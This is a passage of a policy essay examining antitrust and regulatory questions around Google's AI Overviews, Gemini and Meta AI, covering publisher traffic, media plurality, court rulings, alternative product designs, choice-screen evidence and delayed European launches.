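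The journalists worked for organisations that compete with assistants for the public's attention, and Google has since replaced the models they tested. But unlike the audits of AI Overviews, this study compares a built-in assistant with its rivals. Gemini's share of American prompts rose sharply in the following months. If Gemini was still worse than its rivals during that rise, that would support the view that it gained more from Google's distribution than from its own quality. News is only one use of an assistant, so an authority would need similar comparisons for the others.

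### Does Google favour YouTube?

YouTube, which Google owns, was the most cited website in the audit by Xu and colleagues, with 5.5% of the links. Google has a motive to send people there, because it earns advertising revenue from visits to YouTube but not from visits to Wikipedia.

However, the figure is weak evidence of bias. Facebook and Instagram, which belong to Meta, together had 7.3% of the links. Social networks, forums and video sites as a group, including YouTube, also made up a much smaller share of the links in Overviews than of the ordinary results. An enforcer would want to compare YouTube's own share in each, though the ordinary ranking might also favour YouTube. YouTube's share might also reflect a preference for video on some questions, such as how to change a tyre.

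A researcher could separate bias from relevance by studying clips that a broadcaster publishes both on YouTube and on its own website. If Overviews usually cited the YouTube copy, and differences in loading speed, captions or access did not explain it, Google's ownership of YouTube would be a likely reason. Researchers could also show people the cited video and the best page that Google left out, without revealing who hosts either. Google would look biased if people consistently found the YouTube videos less useful. A regulator could require Google to rerun its system with site ownership hidden.

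YouTube's share could also grow without any change in how Google chooses sources. Publishers can now withdraw their articles from AI answers, and as more of them do, more of the remaining material will be on YouTube.

If bias toward YouTube were found, it would be easier to challenge under the DMA than the position of the Overview itself. YouTube is plainly a separate service from Search, so the Commission would not have to decide whether a summary is also a separate service.

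### From fewer visits to less material

A website that loses visitors to AI answers earns less from advertising and subscriptions. On a volunteer forum, fewer visitors means fewer people to ask and answer questions. Either way, the site produces less new material, and later AI answers have less to draw on. This would hurt users of ChatGPT as well as users of Google, because both services rely on the same web.

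Suppose a how-to site can test heat pumps for €20,000 and expects the results to draw a million visits. At €25 per thousand visits, the tests would earn €25,000 and be worth doing. If AI answers take 27% of the visits, the tests would earn only €18,250, and the site drops them. An article that costs the same but would have earned €40,000 still earns €29,200, so the site goes ahead with it. The material lost is therefore mostly material that would barely have covered its costs, and output may fall by much less than traffic.

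Google needs good pages to summarise, which gives it some reason to keep publishers in business. But if Google paid for the heat pump tests and the site published the results, other AI companies could use them too, so each company has an incentive to let another one pay.

Some individual cases fit this account. Xu and colleagues mention Stereogum, a music publisher that blames AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after losing 90% of its traffic. Publishers in trouble are the most likely to make the news, though, and they may have had other problems.

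The best early evidence of how AI assistants affect the supply of information comes from Stack Overflow. Maria del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors (2024) found that activity there fell by 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, relative to similar Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. The average quality of posts, judged by users' votes, did not change noticeably, so the fall was not limited to trivial questions.

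The study supports the claim that AI answers reduce contributions to forums, but not the claim that fewer contributions lead to poorer answers. AI models have become far better at programming since the study, despite having fewer new forum posts to learn from. Journalism is harder to do without than a programming forum, because a model can test its code by running it but has no similar way to find out what a town council decided last night.

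Evidence on publishers' output is more reassuring so far. Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman (2025) found no sign that AI was replacing editorial jobs at news publishers, and found that the share of job advertisements for editorial and content work had risen. Large publishers were adding more images and other rich content to their pages. These findings cover only the first years of AI search, and a publisher may keep its newsroom for some time after its revenue falls.

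New income could also offset the losses. Amazon reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year to use its articles, about 1% of the newspaper's revenue. Most small websites have no such deal. Assistants also send some readers to publishers, but Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

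Xu and colleagues warn of a loop in which publishers produce less, Overviews rely more on social media, and Overviews' claims become less reliable. Their data only partly support this, because the quality of an Overview's sources had little connection to how faithfully it reported them. Worse sources would still lead to worse answers if the Overview faithfully repeated their mistakes.

### One summary in place of several outlets

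Media plurality means that people can get news and opinion from a range of independent outlets, so that no single owner has too much influence over what the public knows. A list of links lets a reader compare how two newspapers report the same strike, while an AI Overview may use both reports but give a single account in its own words. Luis Jiménez of the EBU complained that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences" (Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026)).

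AI search seems to draw on a wider range of sources than ordinary search. The five most cited websites had 20% of the links in AI Overviews, while the top five had 47% of the ordinary links on first pages of results. But few people click on the links in an Overview, so a small newspaper can contribute to the summary without gaining readers.

The wording of a summary may also affect opinion. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies. Australian researchers who collected a week of search results in January 2026 found that Overviews reinforced some conspiracy theories (Ramsay, 2026, *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*).

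It is too early to say that AI answers have replaced a range of news outlets. One in five Britons use AI to get news, but the BBC still dominates (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). Google shows AI Overviews for few trending political queries. The concern will grow if it starts showing them routinely during elections.

### What competition law can count as harm

Accuracy is part of a product's quality, so competition law can take it into account. As with spam in ordinary results, an authority would have to link the errors to Google's market power, which would be hard if other companies' AI search tools make as many mistakes. Because users often can't tell that an answer is wrong, even strong competition might do little to improve accuracy.

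German law offers a narrower route. In the surgeons' lawsuit over an Overview about penis enlargement, the Frankfurt court considered it possible for a dominant firm's false Overview to be an "unreasonable obstruction" of a business, PPC Land reported. The surgeons lost because the rest of the text made clear how the operation works. heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* notes that not every inaccuracy meets the test. Such a case concerns harm to the business that the Overview describes, and readers benefit only indirectly.

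Plurality of sources is harder to fit into competition law. The US Supreme Court came close to treating it as an antitrust goal in 1945, when it applied the Sherman Act to the Associated Press, a news agency whose members could keep rival newspapers out. The Court praised "the widest possible dissemination of information from diverse and antagonistic sources", but the government still had to prove a restraint of trade. An authority today can treat the loss of competing news outlets as a loss of choice for readers, but competition law has no separate way to value the range of viewpoints that would be lost if Google replaced ten newspapers with one excellent summary.

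Laws that directly protect media pluralism mostly deal with mergers. The European Media Freedom Act requires EU countries to assess whether a media merger threatens pluralism, and British ministers can intervene in newspaper mergers for similar reasons. These merger rules don't apply when Google puts a summary above newspapers' links, because Google isn't acquiring a company. The EU's Digital Services Act is more suitable because it requires the largest search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to media pluralism, without requiring proof that Google excluded a rival.

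Ordinary civil law may deal with false statements more quickly than antitrust law. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court, in LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop showing Overviews that linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. The Overviews had confused them with other firms. The publishers relied on a company's right to protect its reputation, so they did not have to prove that Google was dominant. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the links. The court held that an Overview is Google's own statement, and Google said it would appeal (Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

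That remedy helps the companies an Overview defames, but not a patient who gets bad advice about diet. Consumer associations can bring some cases on behalf of the public. One in Germany sued a medical practice over false statements by its website's chatbot, and the court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). That practice was using the chatbot to deal with its own customers. It is less clear that consumer law covers a search engine's mistake about a disease when the search engine is not selling a treatment.

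Transparency rules will do little to improve accuracy. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required disclosure of AI-generated text that informs the public (Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026)), but Google already labels AI Overviews and warns that they can contain mistakes.

In a 2023 case about Facebook's use of personal data, the Court of Justice held that a competition authority may consider a breach of data protection law when it decides whether a dominant firm has abused its position. An authority might argue by analogy that it can also consider a failure to protect media pluralism under the Digital Services Act. It would need to choose its remedy carefully. If Google settled by paying a few large publishers and then relied mainly on their articles, its AI answers could draw on a narrower range of sources than they do now.

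## Product improvement as a defence, and designs that exclude less

A platform that faces any of these claims will probably answer that building in an AI assistant made its product better, and sometimes it will be right. The dispute is then whether the improvement excuses the harm to rivals, and whether the company could have given users much the same benefit with less harm.

### The case for building AI in

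Users mainly gain time. Someone who wonders whether cooked rice can go in the freezer reads two sentences instead of opening three pages. Someone who asks Meta AI a question in WhatsApp doesn't have to find, install and sign in to another app. Savings of a few seconds are easy to miss in a satisfaction survey such as Agarwal and Sen's.

Even Google's critics accept that it is also under pressure from standalone assistants. Singh writes in *The Antitrust Case Against AI Overviews* that AI answer engines are fast replacing search engines as the gateway to the internet. Cohen and Davies concede in *Opt-Out Remedies Will Not Fix AI Overviews* that AI Overviews can reasonably count as a product improvement, which Google made to stop users leaving for chatbots. If the law made Google send people to links while ChatGPT could answer their questions, it would weaken Google in the competition that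 Judge Mehta hoped would erode its monopoly.

ICLE's *Groundhog Day for Publishers* describes three situations in which publishers might lose just as many visits but would have little recourse under antitrust law: a newcomer without market power writes the summaries, Google offers them in a separate service, or Google uses only articles from publishers it has contracts with. Lost traffic alone therefore can't establish a violation. ICLE sees a stronger case against Google for placing its own summaries where rival assistants cannot appear.

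Cohen and Davies disagree. They call harm to rival assistants "a red herring" because Google competes with those assistants through Gemini, which it had kept separate from Search. Their argument has become less convincing since early 2026, now that a follow-up question to an AI Overview leads straight into AI Mode.

The other main argument for leaving integration alone is that courts and regulators are bad at designing products. In *Remedies for Self-Preferencing*, Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn (2026) warn that regulators' preferences may differ sharply from consumers', and that mistakes are harmful in a field that changes as fast as search. They add that authorities rarely test a remedy before imposing it or study it afterwards. Their scepticism runs against the position of one of their funders, FairSearch, a group that lobbied for antitrust action against Google.

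### How each legal system weighs an improvement

In Europe, a product improvement does not automatically defeat an antitrust claim. Persch (2021) explains that the General Court in *Google Shopping* treated Google's claims about quality as a possible justification, which Google had to raise and support with evidence. Proving that it had meant to compete fairly would not have been enough.

A dominant firm can argue that its conduct was objectively necessary, for example for safety. Or it can rely on efficiencies, in which case EU courts require it to show that:

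1. the gains are likely to outweigh the harm to competition and consumers;
2. the conduct produces those gains;
3. the conduct is necessary to achieve them;
4. effective competition survives.

Google's boxes may have helped users, but its defence failed in *Google Shopping* largely because the General Court saw no reason why better results required favouring Google's own service. Google argued that it could not rank rivals' offers by the methods it used for its own, but the court found that Google had not shown that different methods would fail to produce similar results. Persch adds that including rivals would probably have improved the boxes further, since a wider pool is likely to contain more relevant offers. In *Google Android*, too, the Commission found no objective justification for tying Search and Chrome to the Play Store, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's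 *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026).

Google would have a better argument for AI Overviews, because a summary saves time partly by coming first. Agarwal and Sen found that Overviews lower down the page made no difference to clicks, so the prominent position may produce both the benefit and the harm. Google would still have to explain why only its own summaries can have that position.

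American courts put more of the burden on the plaintiff. Under *United States v. Microsoft*, the plaintiff must first show harm to competition. The monopolist can then offer a justification, as long as it is not a pretext, and the plaintiff must either rebut it or prove that the harm outweighs the benefit. Besides the two design choices that the court condemned, the case involved a third, which made Windows sometimes open Internet Explorer even when the user had chosen another default browser. Microsoft gave technical reasons, including that the Windows 98 help system relied on functions that the rival browser Navigator lacked. The government did not rebut them, so the court did not hold Microsoft liable for that choice.

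Some American courts are even more deferential. In *Allied Orthopedic v. Tyco* (2010), a maker of monitors and sensors that measure oxygen in the blood had introduced a new monitor design that did not work with other companies' cheaper sensors. A federal appeals court held that a genuine improvement is lawful unless the firm also does something else anticompetitive, and refused to weigh the benefit against the harm.

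Plaintiffs also can't win just by showing that another design would exclude rivals less. In a 2021 case about college athletes' pay, the Supreme Court said that businesses need not choose the least restrictive way to achieve a legitimate aim. The plaintiff has to identify a substantially less restrictive one. That case concerned an agreement among colleges, and judges are unlikely to be stricter with a single company designing its own product.

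### Davies's reply: the company chose this design

Davies thinks the supposed conflict between competition law and innovation is mostly a conflict between competition and particular designs. He compares a software company to an architect. Materials, cost and building rules limit architects but still allow many different buildings, and two good architects may reasonably choose different ceiling heights. Similarly, Meta and Google could have added generative AI in many ways, and they happened to choose designs that attract antitrust scrutiny.

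This fits European law well, because a firm that relies on efficiencies must show that its conduct was necessary. It also partly answers the objection about courts designing products. Davies would have an authority order the company to stop and leave it to find a lawful design, since its engineers understand the trade-offs better than officials do.

But someone can always think of another design, and Davies's argument works only if that design keeps most of the benefit while excluding rivals less. Leaving the choice to the company is also risky, because it may pick a design that complies with the order but helps nobody.

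### Six other designs

Davies discusses the first five designs below in some form. The sixth is the usual European remedy for defaults.

| Design | Whom it helps most | Cost to users | Theory that would require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Rival assistants; people who don't want AI | Some never find a feature they would like | Tying |
| Lasting off switch | People who dislike the feature | Almost none | Tying |
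| Equal integration | Rival assistants, especially small ones | More setup; privacy and security risks | Refusal to supply or self-preferencing; the DMA on Android |
| No AI answer on news queries | News publishers | Slower answers about the news | Tying or self-preferencing, if news is a second market |
| Ranking Gemini's output | Publishers and rival writers of AI answers | Useful summaries may be harder to find | Self-preferencing; the DMA if the summary is a separate service |
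| Choice of assistant | Rivals that people already know | An interruption during setup | Tying or exclusive distribution |

An opt-in would remove the coercion that a tying case needs, but Davies finds it unsatisfactory. Prompts to switch on Meta AI might themselves count as coercion, and without them many people would never learn that it existed. Meta might also need many users to make the assistant good enough for people to want it. Competition law would not restrict smaller companies in the same way, though Davies notes that data protection law might still require them to ask for consent.

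Europe has tried something similar. After the 2004 decision, Microsoft had to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft charged the same price for both versions, and hardly anyone bought the one without the player.

A lasting off switch is the easiest change to justify, because people who now add "-ai" to every query could stop doing so and everyone else could ignore it. But it would do little for competitors. If 5% of Google's users turned AI Overviews off, and they searched much like everyone else, publishers would recover only about 5% of the clicks they had lost. A switch could therefore defeat a tying claim while leaving most of the exclusion in place.

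Equal integration does more for competition between assistants. Davies suggests that Meta could keep its assistant in WhatsApp if other companies could add theirs with the same access to the search bar and the home screen button. Alternatively, Meta could remove those advantages from Meta AI. Users would have to decide which company to trust with their questions, and WhatsApp would need clear limits on what each assistant could read. The legal basis for requiring this design is weaker than the design itself, because Meta never opened the button to outsiders and most rivals do not depend on WhatsApp, and the DMA settles the question only on Android.

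Few political queries get an AI Overview, so turning off AI answers for news would do Google little harm and return few visits to political news sites. Extending the rule to how-to sites would return more visits but remove many summaries that people find useful. Google would also have to decide whether a question about mortgage rates counts as news on the day the rates change.

The most ambitious alternative is Davies's proposal to rank Gemini's news summaries like any other page. He expects that Google's engineers can work out how to write and index the summaries almost instantly. Ranking them fairly may be harder, because a page written a second ago has no links from other sites and no record of satisfied readers. If Gemini's page deserved first place, publishers would still lose many of the same visits. Rivals that write summaries could gain more than publishers, since they would at least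 have a chance at first place.

They would also need the same format. Hyman and colleagues showed people simulated Google pages and recorded their clicks. An illustrated box labelled Google Shopping got 23.1% of the clicks, and much the same box under an invented name, Netcompare, got 21.1%. When the page had only plain links, Google's got 3.5% and a rival's got 3.9%. Users in the simulation cared much more about pictures and prices than about whose name was on the box. A regulator that let Perplexity compete with an AI Overview, but only as a blue link, would therefore achieve little.

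The publisher opt-out that regulators have pursued can also harm users. Cohen and Davies imagine a newspaper that spends years exposing a politician and has opted out of AI Overviews. Google can still summarise the story from rivals' rewrites, which may be less accurate, and the Overview then credits the rivals. Cohen and Davies also want Google to pay licence fees. But payment may not fully replace lost visits, because a visit can also turn a reader into a subscriber, as Agarwal and Sen point out in ProMarket.

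### Do choice screens work?

A choice screen makes users pick a product from a list before they continue. Browsers provide the best recent evidence, because the DMA has required browser choice screens on iPhones and Android phones since March 2024. The DMA would also require one for a virtual assistant if the Commission designated that assistant.

*The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared daily Firefox use in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 others from 2022 to 2025. From the fifteenth month after the rule took effect, Firefox use was 113% higher on Apple's devices than it would have been without the rule, but only 12% higher on Android. The combined increase was about 26%, because most of Firefox's mobile users were on Android.

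The gap between the two systems probably reflects how many people saw the screen. Apple showed it to existing users who opened its Safari browser, and later again to those who still had Safari as their default. Google showed it mainly on new phones, and only where its Chrome browser was the default. Akesson and colleagues roughly corrected for this using a survey in which 36% of people planned to buy a phone within a year. If everyone who bought an Android phone saw the screen, the effect on them was about 33% (12 ÷ 0.36). If no Samsung phone showed it, and Samsung accounts for 51% of Android use, the effect was about 68% (12 ÷ (0.36 × 0.49)).

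The comparison with other countries makes this much better evidence than the figures published by Mozilla, the developer of Firefox. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* counts choices on the screen, not continued use. The increases in daily users that TechSpot reported, 99% in Germany and 111% in France, are also Mozilla's own figures. However, Akesson's team used Mozilla's data too, and two of its members work at Mozilla. The data cover only Firefox, so they don't show how much Safari or Chrome lost.

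The writer John Gruber, quoted in *Firefox Benefits From Browser Choice Screens* (2025), suspects that some of the new users were confused and wondered what had happened to Safari. Confusion alone seems unlikely to explain an effect that grew for more than a year. But Apple also began putting the chosen browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the screen, so inertia may now keep some people with Firefox, as it once kept them with Safari.

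Vasquez Duque (2026), in *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two*, is more doubtful about choice screens as a remedy. He says people have misread a study of Google's Android screen as proof that such screens can greatly reduce a dominant firm's share. He adds that antitrust specialists assumed for more than ten years that Microsoft's 2010 browser screen had worked. A small browser can double its users without taking much share from the leader, and in the American search experiment, asking users to make an active choice barely changed Bing's share.

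ChatGPT would probably do well on a choice screen for assistants because people know it, but a start-up like Luzia might gain little. An authority that wanted quick results should require platforms to show the screen on phones people already own and to give the chosen assistant the side button as well as an icon.

### What Google's redesigns did for rivals

Google's treatment of maps shows what can happen when the company chooses the remedy. Starting in January 2024, it made the map on desktop results pages in the EU unclickable and removed the link to Google Maps. It could instead have displayed rival maps or let users choose one. *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* (Pape and Rossi, 2026) compares searches and visits in 25 EU countries with those elsewhere.

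After users lost a convenient link to Google Maps, searches for "maps" and "Google Maps" rose by more than 21%, as people looked for another way to reach it. Total visits to Google Maps did not change significantly, though they became about 5% shorter. The study found no corresponding increase in visits to Bing Maps or other competitors.

Pape and Rossi conclude in ProMarket that preference for Google Maps seems to outweigh the trouble of reaching it. That is plausible, but the redesign was a poor test of whether people would use a rival that Google put in front of them. Pape and Rossi themselves recommend making the alternatives more visible.

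The order in *Google Shopping* led Google to add rivals to its pages. Hyman and colleagues ran searches for flights, hotels and Italian restaurants in 30 cities. In France, Germany and Britain, 98% of the results pages had links to rival services as well as Google's own box, while none of the American pages did. But the rival flight services got only a logo and a name, while Google's box showed airlines and prices. Pictures and prices strongly affected clicks in the simulation, so it is not surprising that rivals kept complaining. The researchers think the effect on clicks was probably modest and doubt that it justified years of litigation.

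For AI answers, this evidence favours adding a rival's answer in the same format over removing a link to Google's own service. But none of these studies tested a page with competing AI summaries, and users might find two answers to the same question more annoying than two boxes of shoe listings.

### AI features that reached Europe late

Companies often say that regulation delays their product launches in Europe. The delays are real, but their causes are harder to establish. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran 24,000 queries in 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. The number of countries with AI Overviews rose from 7 to 229, but these did not include France, where Google launched the feature in July 2026, more than two years after its US launch.

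France's long dispute with Google over payment for news may explain that gap better than the DMA does. The DMA is a poor explanation because it applies equally in France and Germany, and Germany had AI Overviews in 2025.

Davies notes that Meta brought Meta AI to Europe in March 2025, after the American launch, and blamed the region's "complex regulatory system" for the delay. Much of the difficulty was with privacy law. In June 2024 Meta had paused its European plans after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to delay training its models on users' public posts.

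Apple's delay is easier to attribute to the DMA. In June 2024 Apple said the law would keep its Apple Intelligence features off European iPhones that year. They arrived there in April 2025, about six months after their American release. Mac owners in Europe could use them from the start in American English. The DMA's duties for operating systems cover the iPhone's system but not the Mac's, while privacy law applies to both, so privacy law would not explain the difference. Still, the Commission had not ordered Apple to withhold anything, and Apple eventually launched the features on European iPhones with the DMA still in force.

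Delaying a feature deprives users of its benefits in the meantime. Judging by the satisfaction scores in the American experiment, users may have noticed little benefit from AI Overviews. Those scores do not apply to features such as live translation, which a traveller who shares no language with the people around them would miss immediately.
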